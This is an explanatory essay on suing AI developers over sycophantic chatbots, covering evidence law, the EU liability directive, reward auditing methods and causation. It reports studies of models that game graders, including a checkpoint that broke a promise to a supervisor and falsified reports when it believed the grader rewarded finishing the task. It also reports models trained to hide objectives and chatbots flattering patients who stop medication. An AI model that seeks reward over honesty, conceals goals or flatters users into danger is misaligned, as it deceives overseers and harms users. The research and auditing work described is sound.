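Suppose a developer's lawyers commission a review of whether an approval signal leads its chatbot to flatter patients. If the findings are alarming, the company may try to withhold the review under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the reward weight and the test results in an engineer's files remain open to discovery even if someone copied in a lawyer. When a document served both legal and business purposes, the Ninth Circuit asks which was primary. A routine pre-release test should not qualify for the privilege.

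A related rule protects material that a company prepares for litigation. An opponent can still obtain the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Test results from a checkpoint that no longer exists could meet that standard.

Privilege also has an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud, and two courts have disagreed about how it applies to Meta's research on teenagers. On 23 October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams, in *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, ruled for the District of Columbia, which was suing Meta under its consumer protection law. She had read four internal documents in which researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. In two, the advice was to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use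 them. The lawyers used words including "remove", "block" and "limit", and gave the advice while related lawsuits were under way.

Williams rejected the argument that Meta had given up its privilege by publicly denying that it buried research. But she held that the exception applied, because in the District it also covers misconduct that undermines the court process. She found only probable cause, not that Meta had done anything wrong. In July 2026 the District's appeal court declined to intervene. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, says the reason was the absence of a "clear and indisputable error", so the appeal court did not necessarily endorse the ruling.

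In the federal social media cases in California, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang considered the same four documents and kept them privileged. Berman explains that Kang saw no spoliation, because Meta still had the versions of its research from before the lawyers' advice. Some of the proposed edits had never been made. Kang ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions, and left the plaintiffs free to try again if those versions turned out not to exist. Earlier versions may be nearly as useful to a claimant as the lawyers' messages, because jurors could see, for example, that a draft report on a chatbot warned of sycophancy and the final report didn't.

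The exception is unlikely to apply to a review that a developer commissions after the harm is over. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about AI training, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson (2025) refused to apply it to a document that Meta created after the alleged crime.

A developer can also lose its privilege by relying on legal advice in its defence. Wang had held that OpenAI lost the privilege over its lawyers' discussions of the deleted book collections, partly because it had told the authors that it deleted them "due to their non-use". Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, reversed her decision because the explanation revealed no legal advice and OpenAI had denied wilful infringement without claiming that it believed its conduct was lawful. Under the same reasoning, a developer accused of negligence could present its engineers' tests and keep its lawyers' review private. But if it told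 jurors that its lawyers had cleared the approval signal, it would probably have to disclose what they had said.

### Expert evidence about rewards

Jurors will need experts to interpret reward records, and a judge decides which experts they hear. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors a judge may consider, including whether the method has been tested and reviewed by other scientists, its error rate, the standards governing its use and how widely experts accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must also check the reliability of testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

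California's equivalent is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, blamed the university for a botched clinical trial. Its expert estimated lost profits of $220 million to $1.2 billion, on the theory that the company would have grown to rival the market leaders. Sargon's 1998 profit was about $101,000. The Supreme Court of California upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate as speculation. An expert would face the same objection if they testified that a lower approval weight would have stopped a chatbot from flattering patients, but had not trained or tested a model at that weight.

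A comparison of two models that differ only in one reward signal should do well under either standard, because the expert can state the error rate and the other side can repeat the experiment. The most likely objection is that the expert tested the wrong model. If the expert used a small open model because the developer's was unavailable, the judge may decide that the results show too little about ChatGPT. Restrictions on access can therefore deprive a claimant of expert testimony as well as training records.

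Interpretability research, which tries to identify what inside a model produces a particular behaviour, will face more resistance. An expert might testify that a certain pattern of activity in the model represents agreement with the user, and that it was strong when the model wrote the answer about the tablets. Researchers have published and tested such methods, but the methods have no agreed error rate for a claim about one reply. California also requires, under *People v. Kelly* (1976), that a new scientific technique be generally accepted by the relevant scientists. A claimant would be safer using interpretability evidence to support a comparison of models than relying on it as the only proof.

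Judges can be receptive to novel software evidence if the expert's analysis is thorough. In August 2013 Toyota asked the federal court to strike Barr's report (Bronstad, 2013, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*). It also filed a motion challenging Barr in *Bookout*, which Judge Patricia Parrish denied in September, a month before the verdict, according to Cole Legal Group (2013).

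### Fixes made after the injury

Jurors may never hear about some of the most persuasive evidence, such as OpenAI's rollback of the April 2025 update. If a company takes a step after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the claimant from using that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists mainly because companies might put off repairs if claimants could use them as evidence of fault.

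The rule against using a later fix as evidence has limits. A claimant can use the fix to show that a safer design was feasible, but only if the developer disputes this, so a careful developer will concede it. The rule also covers the fix itself, not every later statement about the problem. The Ninth Circuit has treated reports written after an accident as outside the rule, so OpenAI's published account of what went wrong with GPT-4o might be admissible in a federal court in California even if the rollback was not.

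California's rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, bars evidence of later safety measures only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the plaintiff blamed a crash on the aluminium gearbox of a Scout, an off-road vehicle. After the accident, the maker switched to malleable iron. The Supreme Court of California let the jury hear about the change because strict liability doesn't depend on negligence or culpable conduct. It also doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unchanged, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep one improvement out of evidence.

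| Claim | Can a later change to the reward help prove it? |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, California court | Yes, under *Ault* |
| Negligence, California court | No |
| Strict liability or negligence, federal court | No, except for another purpose such as disputed feasibility |

Most federal courts apply Rule 407 even when state law governs the rest of the case. OpenAI's later fixes could therefore be more useful as evidence in *Raine* and the other state cases than in *Lyons*, the federal one. The fixes also give plaintiffs another reason to care whether ChatGPT is a product, because *Ault* would no longer help them if a California judge followed Kuhl's reasoning about social media and allowed only negligence claims. Where a plaintiff pleads both negligence and strict liability, the judge can tell jurors to consider the fix only for strict liability, though jurors may find that hard.

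### The European Union's new rules

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make several of these disputes easier for claimants. The directive holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers psychological harm, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Buse's *What Will Change with the New EU Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853* notes that the definition of a product now includes software, whether people install it or use it online. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

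A developer could still argue that bad advice isn't a defect in the software. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though a column in it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The man with the tablets would reply, as he would in California, that the fault was in the training. European courts will have to decide which view is better, much as American courts must with the mushroom book.

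Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. If the claimant asks for relevant evidence and has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose it. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be very important if the evidence were a large file of reward scores.

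The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive requires courts to presume some of this in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect |
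| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. Under the first, a court would presume a model defective if its developer disobeyed an order to disclose its reward weights. This is much tougher on a secretive developer than the American rule on lost records, because the claimant doesn't have to show that the developer meant to hide anything.

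The last presumption addresses a problem that disclosure can't solve. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. They found that even if the defendant cooperated and supplied its documentation, training data and logs, an expert could still struggle to prove a defect or what had caused the harm, partly because AI systems are opaque and unpredictable. Under the directive, a claimant in that position needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. National courts will have to decide how much evidence that takes and what counts as excessive difficulty.

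A developer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may exclude this defence in some cases. Developers would find it hard to use this defence for a thumbs-up signal, because by November 2024 researchers had published a warning about training on user feedback.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Hungary was the first to do so, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Germany's new rules cover apps and AI systems and take effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). But Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found in mid-2026 that many states had made little progress. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and can only ask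 the court to interpret existing national law in line with it. The old rules also still apply to products already on the market, so the new ones don't cover the GPT-4o update of April 2025 in any member state.

The directive doesn't help with negligence claims. A separate proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in those claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back. For now, someone in Europe who claims that a developer chose a reward carelessly has to rely on national rules of proof.

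## Auditing a reward signal

Even if a court orders the developer to give its reward code, reward models and checkpoints to the experts working for the man with the tablets, the experts still have to work out what the training rewarded. The names of the signals may not help. OpenAI had all its own records but took months to discover that one of its reward signals was teaching ChatGPT to talk about goblins.

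### OpenAI's goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the company to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

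Mentions of creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most were in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt included instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness, but the passages OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

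OpenAI suspected that training had caused the references to creatures. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher, with a "positive uplift" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

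The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which creature words raised scores, so it doesn't mean that an answer with a goblin beat one without 76.2% of the time. A dataset counts the same whether creature words raised scores very slightly or a lot, and OpenAI's account doesn't include the size of the effect or the number of datasets.

The Nerdy reward did not explain why goblins also turned up for people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Since the reward applied only with the prompt, the habit had probably spread beyond it. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because some answers that earned a high Nerdy score contained creatures, and using such answers as fine-tuning examples reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning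 data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to limit these mentions.

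Goblins are harmless, but flattery could spread the same way. If a developer rewarded agreement only in a "supportive" personality, the man with the tablets might get the flattering answer even if he hadn't chosen that personality. Removing the personality from the menu might not protect the next patient.

Outsiders could see the habit but not its cause. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes a Google employee who searched his chat logs and found that an agent running on GPT-5.5 had used "goblin" several times in one day. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line tool, so people also found the instruction not to mention goblins or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo could not tell why the rule mattered so much. An outsider could have learned more by switching between personalities and counting how often each used the word. But only someone with internal access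 could compare the reward scores, follow the habit through training or search the fine-tuning data.

OpenAI's own evidence is also incomplete, because it has not reported training the same model without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data together, so even if a successor model never mentioned goblins, that would not show which change had worked.

### Reading the reward code

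The cheapest audit is to read the code that calculates the reward. An expert needs the version that actually ran, its settings, the instructions for any model that graded answers, and the history of changes, which version-control software normally records with dates and authors. The expert lists every signal and its weight, checks the list against the logs of the run, and tries to establish from the history who changed what, when and why.

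For a reward like the one Mistral published, which gives fixed points for format, correctness and language, reading the code might be most of the audit. Reading the code could also show whether an approval weight of 0.8 was a deliberate choice, and so a design defect, or a coding error, and so a manufacturing defect. The code's change history could support a negligence claim if someone raised the weight after a colleague had objected.

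Reading the code is much less useful when the score comes from a reward model. The code may contain just one line that sends the answer to the reward model and gets a number back. Someone reading OpenAI's code would presumably have found a signal for the Nerdy personality but no mention of goblins.

### Scoring matched pairs of answers

An expert can test how a feature of an answer affects a reward model's scores by having the model score two versions that differ only in that feature. The expert might take 200 answers about prescribed medicine, write a second version of each that also praises the user's plan to stop taking the medicine, and score all 400. If the flattering version scores higher in 130 of the 200 pairs, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The expert should report both that share and the average gap in scores, because flattery can raise scores often but only slightly.

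This method only requires running the reward model, so the developer could keep the parameters on its own computers. That makes it easier to reconcile with trade secrecy than most alternatives. The main technical difficulty is changing only one thing between the versions being compared. If the flattering versions are also longer, the reward model may be responding to length rather than flattery.

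The expert also has to know what to test for, and recent research has tried to automate the search. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and tests them on altered answers. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one public reward model, the method identified six likely biases, including a preference for padded answers, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The researchers then used these findings to retrain three reward models. All three did better on two tests of bias and kept most of their general ability, which suggests the biases were real and a developer could have reduced them.

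*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten leading public reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored single-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It compared the rankings of words about relationships, such as "love", and words about individual achievement, such as "success". On positive questions, the Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher than the Llama-based models did, and achievement words lower. On average, the ten top-scoring words overall included five about relationships and none about achievement for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models.

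The difference appeared even when the developer and the training data were the same, so it came from the model the developer started with. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference was hard to remove. A reward model's scores can therefore reflect a preference that is in neither the reward code nor the human judgments used to train it. An expert should ask for the starting model too, though these results are for one-word answers and may not hold for a conversation about blood pressure.

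Some benchmarks reward the wrong things, which limits what a developer can prove by showing that its reward model does well on standard ones. *UNMASK* (2026) applied an automatic search for shortcuts to RewardBench2, a widely used set of preferred and rejected answers. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted an answer's label with 100% precision. In the maths questions, the preferred answer depended more on a teacherly opening than on correctness. A reward model could do well on such questions by judging style. *SteerRM* (2026) cites results from another benchmark, RM-Bench, whose hardest setting controls for style. Many reward models did little better than guessing in that setting.

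An expert has to test the chatbot itself to see what it learned, because even a perfect test of the reward model would not show this. The reward model may supply only one of several training signals, and another signal may cancel the reward model's bias toward flattery.

### Tracking a behaviour across checkpoints

An expert can give each saved checkpoint the same prompts and plot how often a behaviour occurs. If flattery jumps between two checkpoints, and the change history shows that the developer raised the approval weight in between, the higher weight is a likely cause. The timing alone doesn't prove it, because the developer may have changed the data at the same time.

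A more worrying possibility is that the model behaves well in tests because it has learned to give graders what they reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tried to measure this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example from their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

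The researchers could not simply tell a model what its grader wanted, because capable models may recognise such a statement as a test. Instead they made two copies of the model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style:

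**grader gap = rate when the grader rewards the style − rate when leadership prefers it**

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The design only works if the documents describe a conflict between the grader and leadership. If they had described only the grader's preference, the model might have concluded that everyone wanted the same thing, and a helpful model would have behaved like a reward-seeking one.

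To check the method, the team trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement usually identified whom a copy had been trained to please, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers think they had trained that copy less successfully, but the test can still give the wrong answer. They also tested two models that another lab, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat for reward. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

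Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints from an o3 training run. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each to cover three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, leadership, users and an invented EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The most striking result concerned honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise:

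| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewarded finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The opposite documents made it much more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

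These checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on public checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but did not find it. Where the effect does occur, a developer's good results on safety tests would be weaker evidence of a safe design, because the model might behave differently when it did not expect to be graded.

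### Retraining without the signal

Ablation is the most direct way to find out what a signal did. The expert restarts training from a checkpoint saved before the developer introduced the signal, and leaves the signal out. Because training involves chance, a careful expert would run it several times with the signal and several times without it.

Auditing a reward signal takes the developer's code, data, starting checkpoint and a lot of computing power. It is much easier with the language model Olmo, because its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the data, checkpoints and training recipes. According to Ai2, the company Goodfire used these materials to investigate a safety problem. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had made Olmo more capable, but also more willing to give dangerous instructions if a user presented the request as fiction.

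Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. Because the pairs were public, the researchers could identify individual examples, change the training and measure the result. They also found that training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that nobody would have thought to test for.

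The case concerns training data rather than a reward weight, and Ai2 has an interest in advertising its openness. Still, it shows that an outside team with full access can trace a bad tendency to the examples behind it and then test a fix.

An ablation can also make a harmful signal seem harmless. If two signals both reward flattery and either is enough to teach it, removing only one would change little. The expert would have to remove both to see their effect, and with ten signals there are 45 possible pairs. Methods that need less compute may eventually help experts choose which runs to repeat. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

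### Inferring the objective from outputs

If the developer won't provide its records, an expert can try to work backwards from what the model does. The reward formula makes this possible in theory. In the invented example, the starting model flatters 20% of the time, so the odds of flattery are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. After training with an approval weight of 0.8 it flatters about 40% of the time, which is odds of about 0.67. The difference between the rewards for the two answers is then:

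**reward gap = β × log(odds after training ÷ odds before training)**

With β at 0.1, this comes to 0.1 × log(0.67 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.1. That matches the actual difference between the rewards for the flattering answer (1.32) and the honest one (1.22).

But an outsider would not know β. An approval weight of 1.0 with β at 0.2 would produce the same model, because the reward gap and the penalty on drift would both double. An expert could therefore tell from the outputs that training favoured flattery, but not whether the developer set the weight at 0.8 or 1.0. Real training also rarely reaches the formula's optimum. The expert would also need the model from before reinforcement learning, which developers of closed models seldom release.

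Christian and colleagues used the same mathematics to compare Llama with Gemma. They calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, and "Freedom" ranked at the top and "Love" near the bottom. Very rare words can produce huge ratios even though neither model would ever use them, so the researchers gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use. They tested this adjusted score on a version of Gemma they had trained to favour ten words about authority, and it picked out those words better than the alternatives they tried.

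Their comparison also shows how a lawyer could misuse the method. The calculation gives an implied reward for almost any two models, whether or not anyone used that reward in training. Meta, for example, did not make Llama by training Gemma with a reward for "Freedom". An expert should therefore not present the result as the developer's actual objective.

Conversation is a simpler way to study outputs, and the only one open to most claimants before discovery. An auditor, either a person or another AI model, talks to the chatbot about many subjects and reports any suspicious tendency. This can produce false alarms. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an AI auditor examined models in which the researchers had planted hidden preferences. In about a quarter of its sessions, it reported a bias towards nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. At that rate, if sessions were independent, an expert who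 ran ten would have a 94% chance of at least one such false alarm. The researchers therefore counted how many separate sessions found the same preference, which is also a much better rule for an expert witness.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A model may also have an objective that it does not reveal in conversation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such an objective. They trained a model to have 52 biases based on false claims about what reward models prefer, according to *Diff Mining* (2026). These included biases about recipes and about code in particular programming languages. The researchers then trained the model to hide the biases.

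Four teams of people audited a model with a planted objective, without being told what the objective was, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to establish an error rate. A court would also want to know how often auditors report finding such an objective in a model that has none, and this test could not measure that because its only model had one.

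Later researchers have reused the model to test automatic methods. *Diff Mining* compares how strongly a model favours each possible next word before and after fine-tuning. On the model with 52 biases, the words that stood out included "AI", which was the theme all the biases shared, and words connected with individual biases. The results depended on the texts used for the comparison, so an expert who tried only one collection of texts could miss a bias.

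*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or deferring to users who are wrong, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

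| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus adjustments to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent reliably detected flattery through chat alone, because the models flattered people in ordinary answers. Deference was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 investigations with chat alone, and in 41 when it could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool. The man's lawyers should therefore not conclude much from a few polite conversations in which the chatbot corrected their mistakes.

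Tools that examine the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easier to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession. The adjustments for honesty often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training.

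A developer can do more with the internals of its own model because it can examine them during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a correlation would.

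### Choosing a method

| Method | Access | Cost | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Reward code, settings and change history | Low | Strong on what the developer coded, weak on what the model learned |
| Scoring matched pairs | Use of the reward model | Low | Strong on what the reward model favours, moderate on the chatbot |
| Tracking checkpoints | Saved checkpoints and a record of changes | Moderate | Good on when a habit grew, weak on why |
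| Measuring reward-seeking | Checkpoints and the ability to fine-tune them | High | Moderate, with mixed results so far |
| Ablation | The full training process | Very high | Strongest on what caused a tendency |
| Inferring from outputs | Chat, or word probabilities from two models | Low to moderate | Good on a tendency, weak on the reward behind it |
| Searching the internals | The model's parameters | Moderate to high | Useful for leads, weak alone |

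Matched pairs are the best starting point for most claimants because they are cheap, a jury can understand them, and the developer's experts can repeat the test. If the reward model favours flattery, the change history and the checkpoints can show whether the chatbot became more flattering when the developer began using that reward model. An ablation would be worth its cost mainly in a large case, or where a developer blames the data. Even an ablation proves only that a signal made flattery more common, so a claimant would still have to connect the signal to one person's injury.

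### If the developer supplies a different reward model

All the tests of a reward model assume that the developer has supplied the one it used in training. A company can have dozens of versions, so it might supply the wrong one by mistake, and a dishonest company might do so on purpose. If it supplied the latest version, and that version had been retrained to be less sycophantic, the expert would find no preference for flattery and the developer would appear to have a good defence.

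The simplest check is to rescore answers from the original training run with the supplied reward model and compare the results with the scores recorded at the time. The expert, not the developer, should choose the answers at random. Small differences can come from the hardware, but large ones would mean that the reward model or its settings had changed. If the supplied model disagrees noticeably with the original on 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If they disagree on only one answer in 10,000, the expert would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance. The expert should also sample separately from conversations about medicine, where a substitute model is most likely to differ from the original.

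The check fails if the developer kept no scores or has altered them. An expert with checkpoints could then resume training briefly from one of them, using the supplied reward model, and see whether the result resembles the next saved checkpoint. If the original model became more flattering over that period and the retrained one did not, the developer would have to explain why. A small mismatch would prove little because training is partly random. A developer willing to forge scores might also forge checkpoints, and only records that the developer could not secretly change after the run would rule that out.

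## Proving that the objective caused the injury

The man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets has to prove that the approval signal led to his own stroke, not only that it made the chatbot flatter patients more often. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims against OpenAI to depend on causation. A plaintiff who challenges a training objective has to prove more than most of those plaintiffs do, because the chain of causes starts before the conversation.

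His lawyers have to establish four links:

| Link | Evidence that would establish it | What usually breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward changed the model | An ablation, or tests of checkpoints from before and after the change | The developer changed several things at once, or deleted the checkpoints |
| The changed model produced the harmful reply | The transcript, a record of which version wrote it, and failure rates for both models | A different version wrote it, or the system prompt, memory or a web page explains it |
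| The reply influenced the person | Messages before and after, pharmacy records, what he told his family | He had already decided, or a friend gave him the same advice |
| The injury followed | Medical records and a doctor's testimony | The stroke would probably have happened anyway |

The developer holds most of the evidence for the first two links, but the last two depend mainly on facts about the man's life. He could prove everything about the training and still lose because of his medical history.

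### But-for causes, substantial factors and intervening acts

The usual test of causation is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defect. Here that means asking what would have happened if the chatbot had been trained on the safer objective, rather than if there had been no chatbot. If a model trained with an approval weight of 0.4 would also have praised the man for stopping his tablets, then the weight of 0.8, even if choosing it was reckless, did not cause his stroke.

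California asks jurors whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's Supreme Court endorsed this test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), which Ayanian cites. The case concerned a boy who drowned on a trip with a friend's family. The court rejected an older instruction about "proximate cause", partly because jurors might take it to mean the cause nearest in time. This helps plaintiffs who blame a decision a developer made months before the injury. Under the standard instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Jurors must still consider but-for causation, because a defect is not normally a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

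A developer can also blame an intervening act, something a person did between the defect and the injury. Such an act generally relieves the developer of liability only if it was unforeseeable. In *Weirum*, the radio station was liable even though its listeners chose to race, because it should have expected them to. The man with the tablets also made his own choice, but the chatbot had praised that choice. His failure to ask a doctor would more likely reduce his damages than defeat his claim.

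Causation is harder to prove when the injury is a suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could have controlled it, but may be liable if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse. Judges may not apply this rule in the same way to product claims or to a chatbot that discussed the suicide. The question will come up often, since five of the eight ChatGPT cases described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) are wrongful-death claims. Plaintiffs in four of the eight also plead negligence per se, in which breaking a statute creates a presumption of carelessness, but a plaintiff must still connect the breach to the death.

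A case filed in October 2026 involves a shorter causal chain. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If her doses matched the schedule, that would be strong evidence that the reply influenced her. Doctors already know that stopping such drugs can cause seizures.

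Claims over violence against other people involve an extra causal link, because the user's crime comes between the AI's reply and the victim's injury. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360. The Soelberg cases involve both violence and suicide. The state case focuses on his mother's death and the federal case on his suicide, according to Daily Journal. The same conversations could be a substantial factor in one death but not the other.

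### When a higher rate proves one person's case

Courts already have a way to use evidence of a general risk to decide what caused one person's injury, which they developed in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. In *Daubert*, two boys had been born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. After the US Supreme Court sent the case back, the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held in 1995 that statistics alone could prove that Bendectin caused the boys' defects only if they showed that it more than doubled the risk. If it did, more than half of the defects among exposed children would be due to the drug, so any one exposed child's defect would more likely than not be due to it.

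The same reasoning can be applied to harmful replies:

**excess share = (rate under the disputed objective − rate under the alternative) ÷ rate under the disputed objective**

| Harmful replies per million, disputed objective | Harmful replies per million, alternative | Excess share | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 75% | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | No, exactly even |
| 1.6 | 1 | 37.5% | No |

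An objective that raises harmful replies by 60% could injure many people, and none of them could prove a case this way. The Ninth Circuit allowed that an increase too small to prove causation by itself might be enough when combined with other evidence about the individual.

The 75% is an average, and it applies to the man's own case only under certain assumptions. Both rates must be accurate, which requires very large tests. They must also come from conversations like his, since a reward might make a model much worse with patients and no worse with programmers. The harmful replies must be equally dangerous under both objectives. Finally, his case must be typical. If he had told the chatbot to agree with whatever he said, the alternative model might have flattered him too.

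If those assumptions hold, 75% is a minimum. The man's chance of a safe answer was exactly 75% only if all of the alternative's failures would have happened in conversations where the disputed model also failed. If some would have happened in other conversations, his chance was higher.

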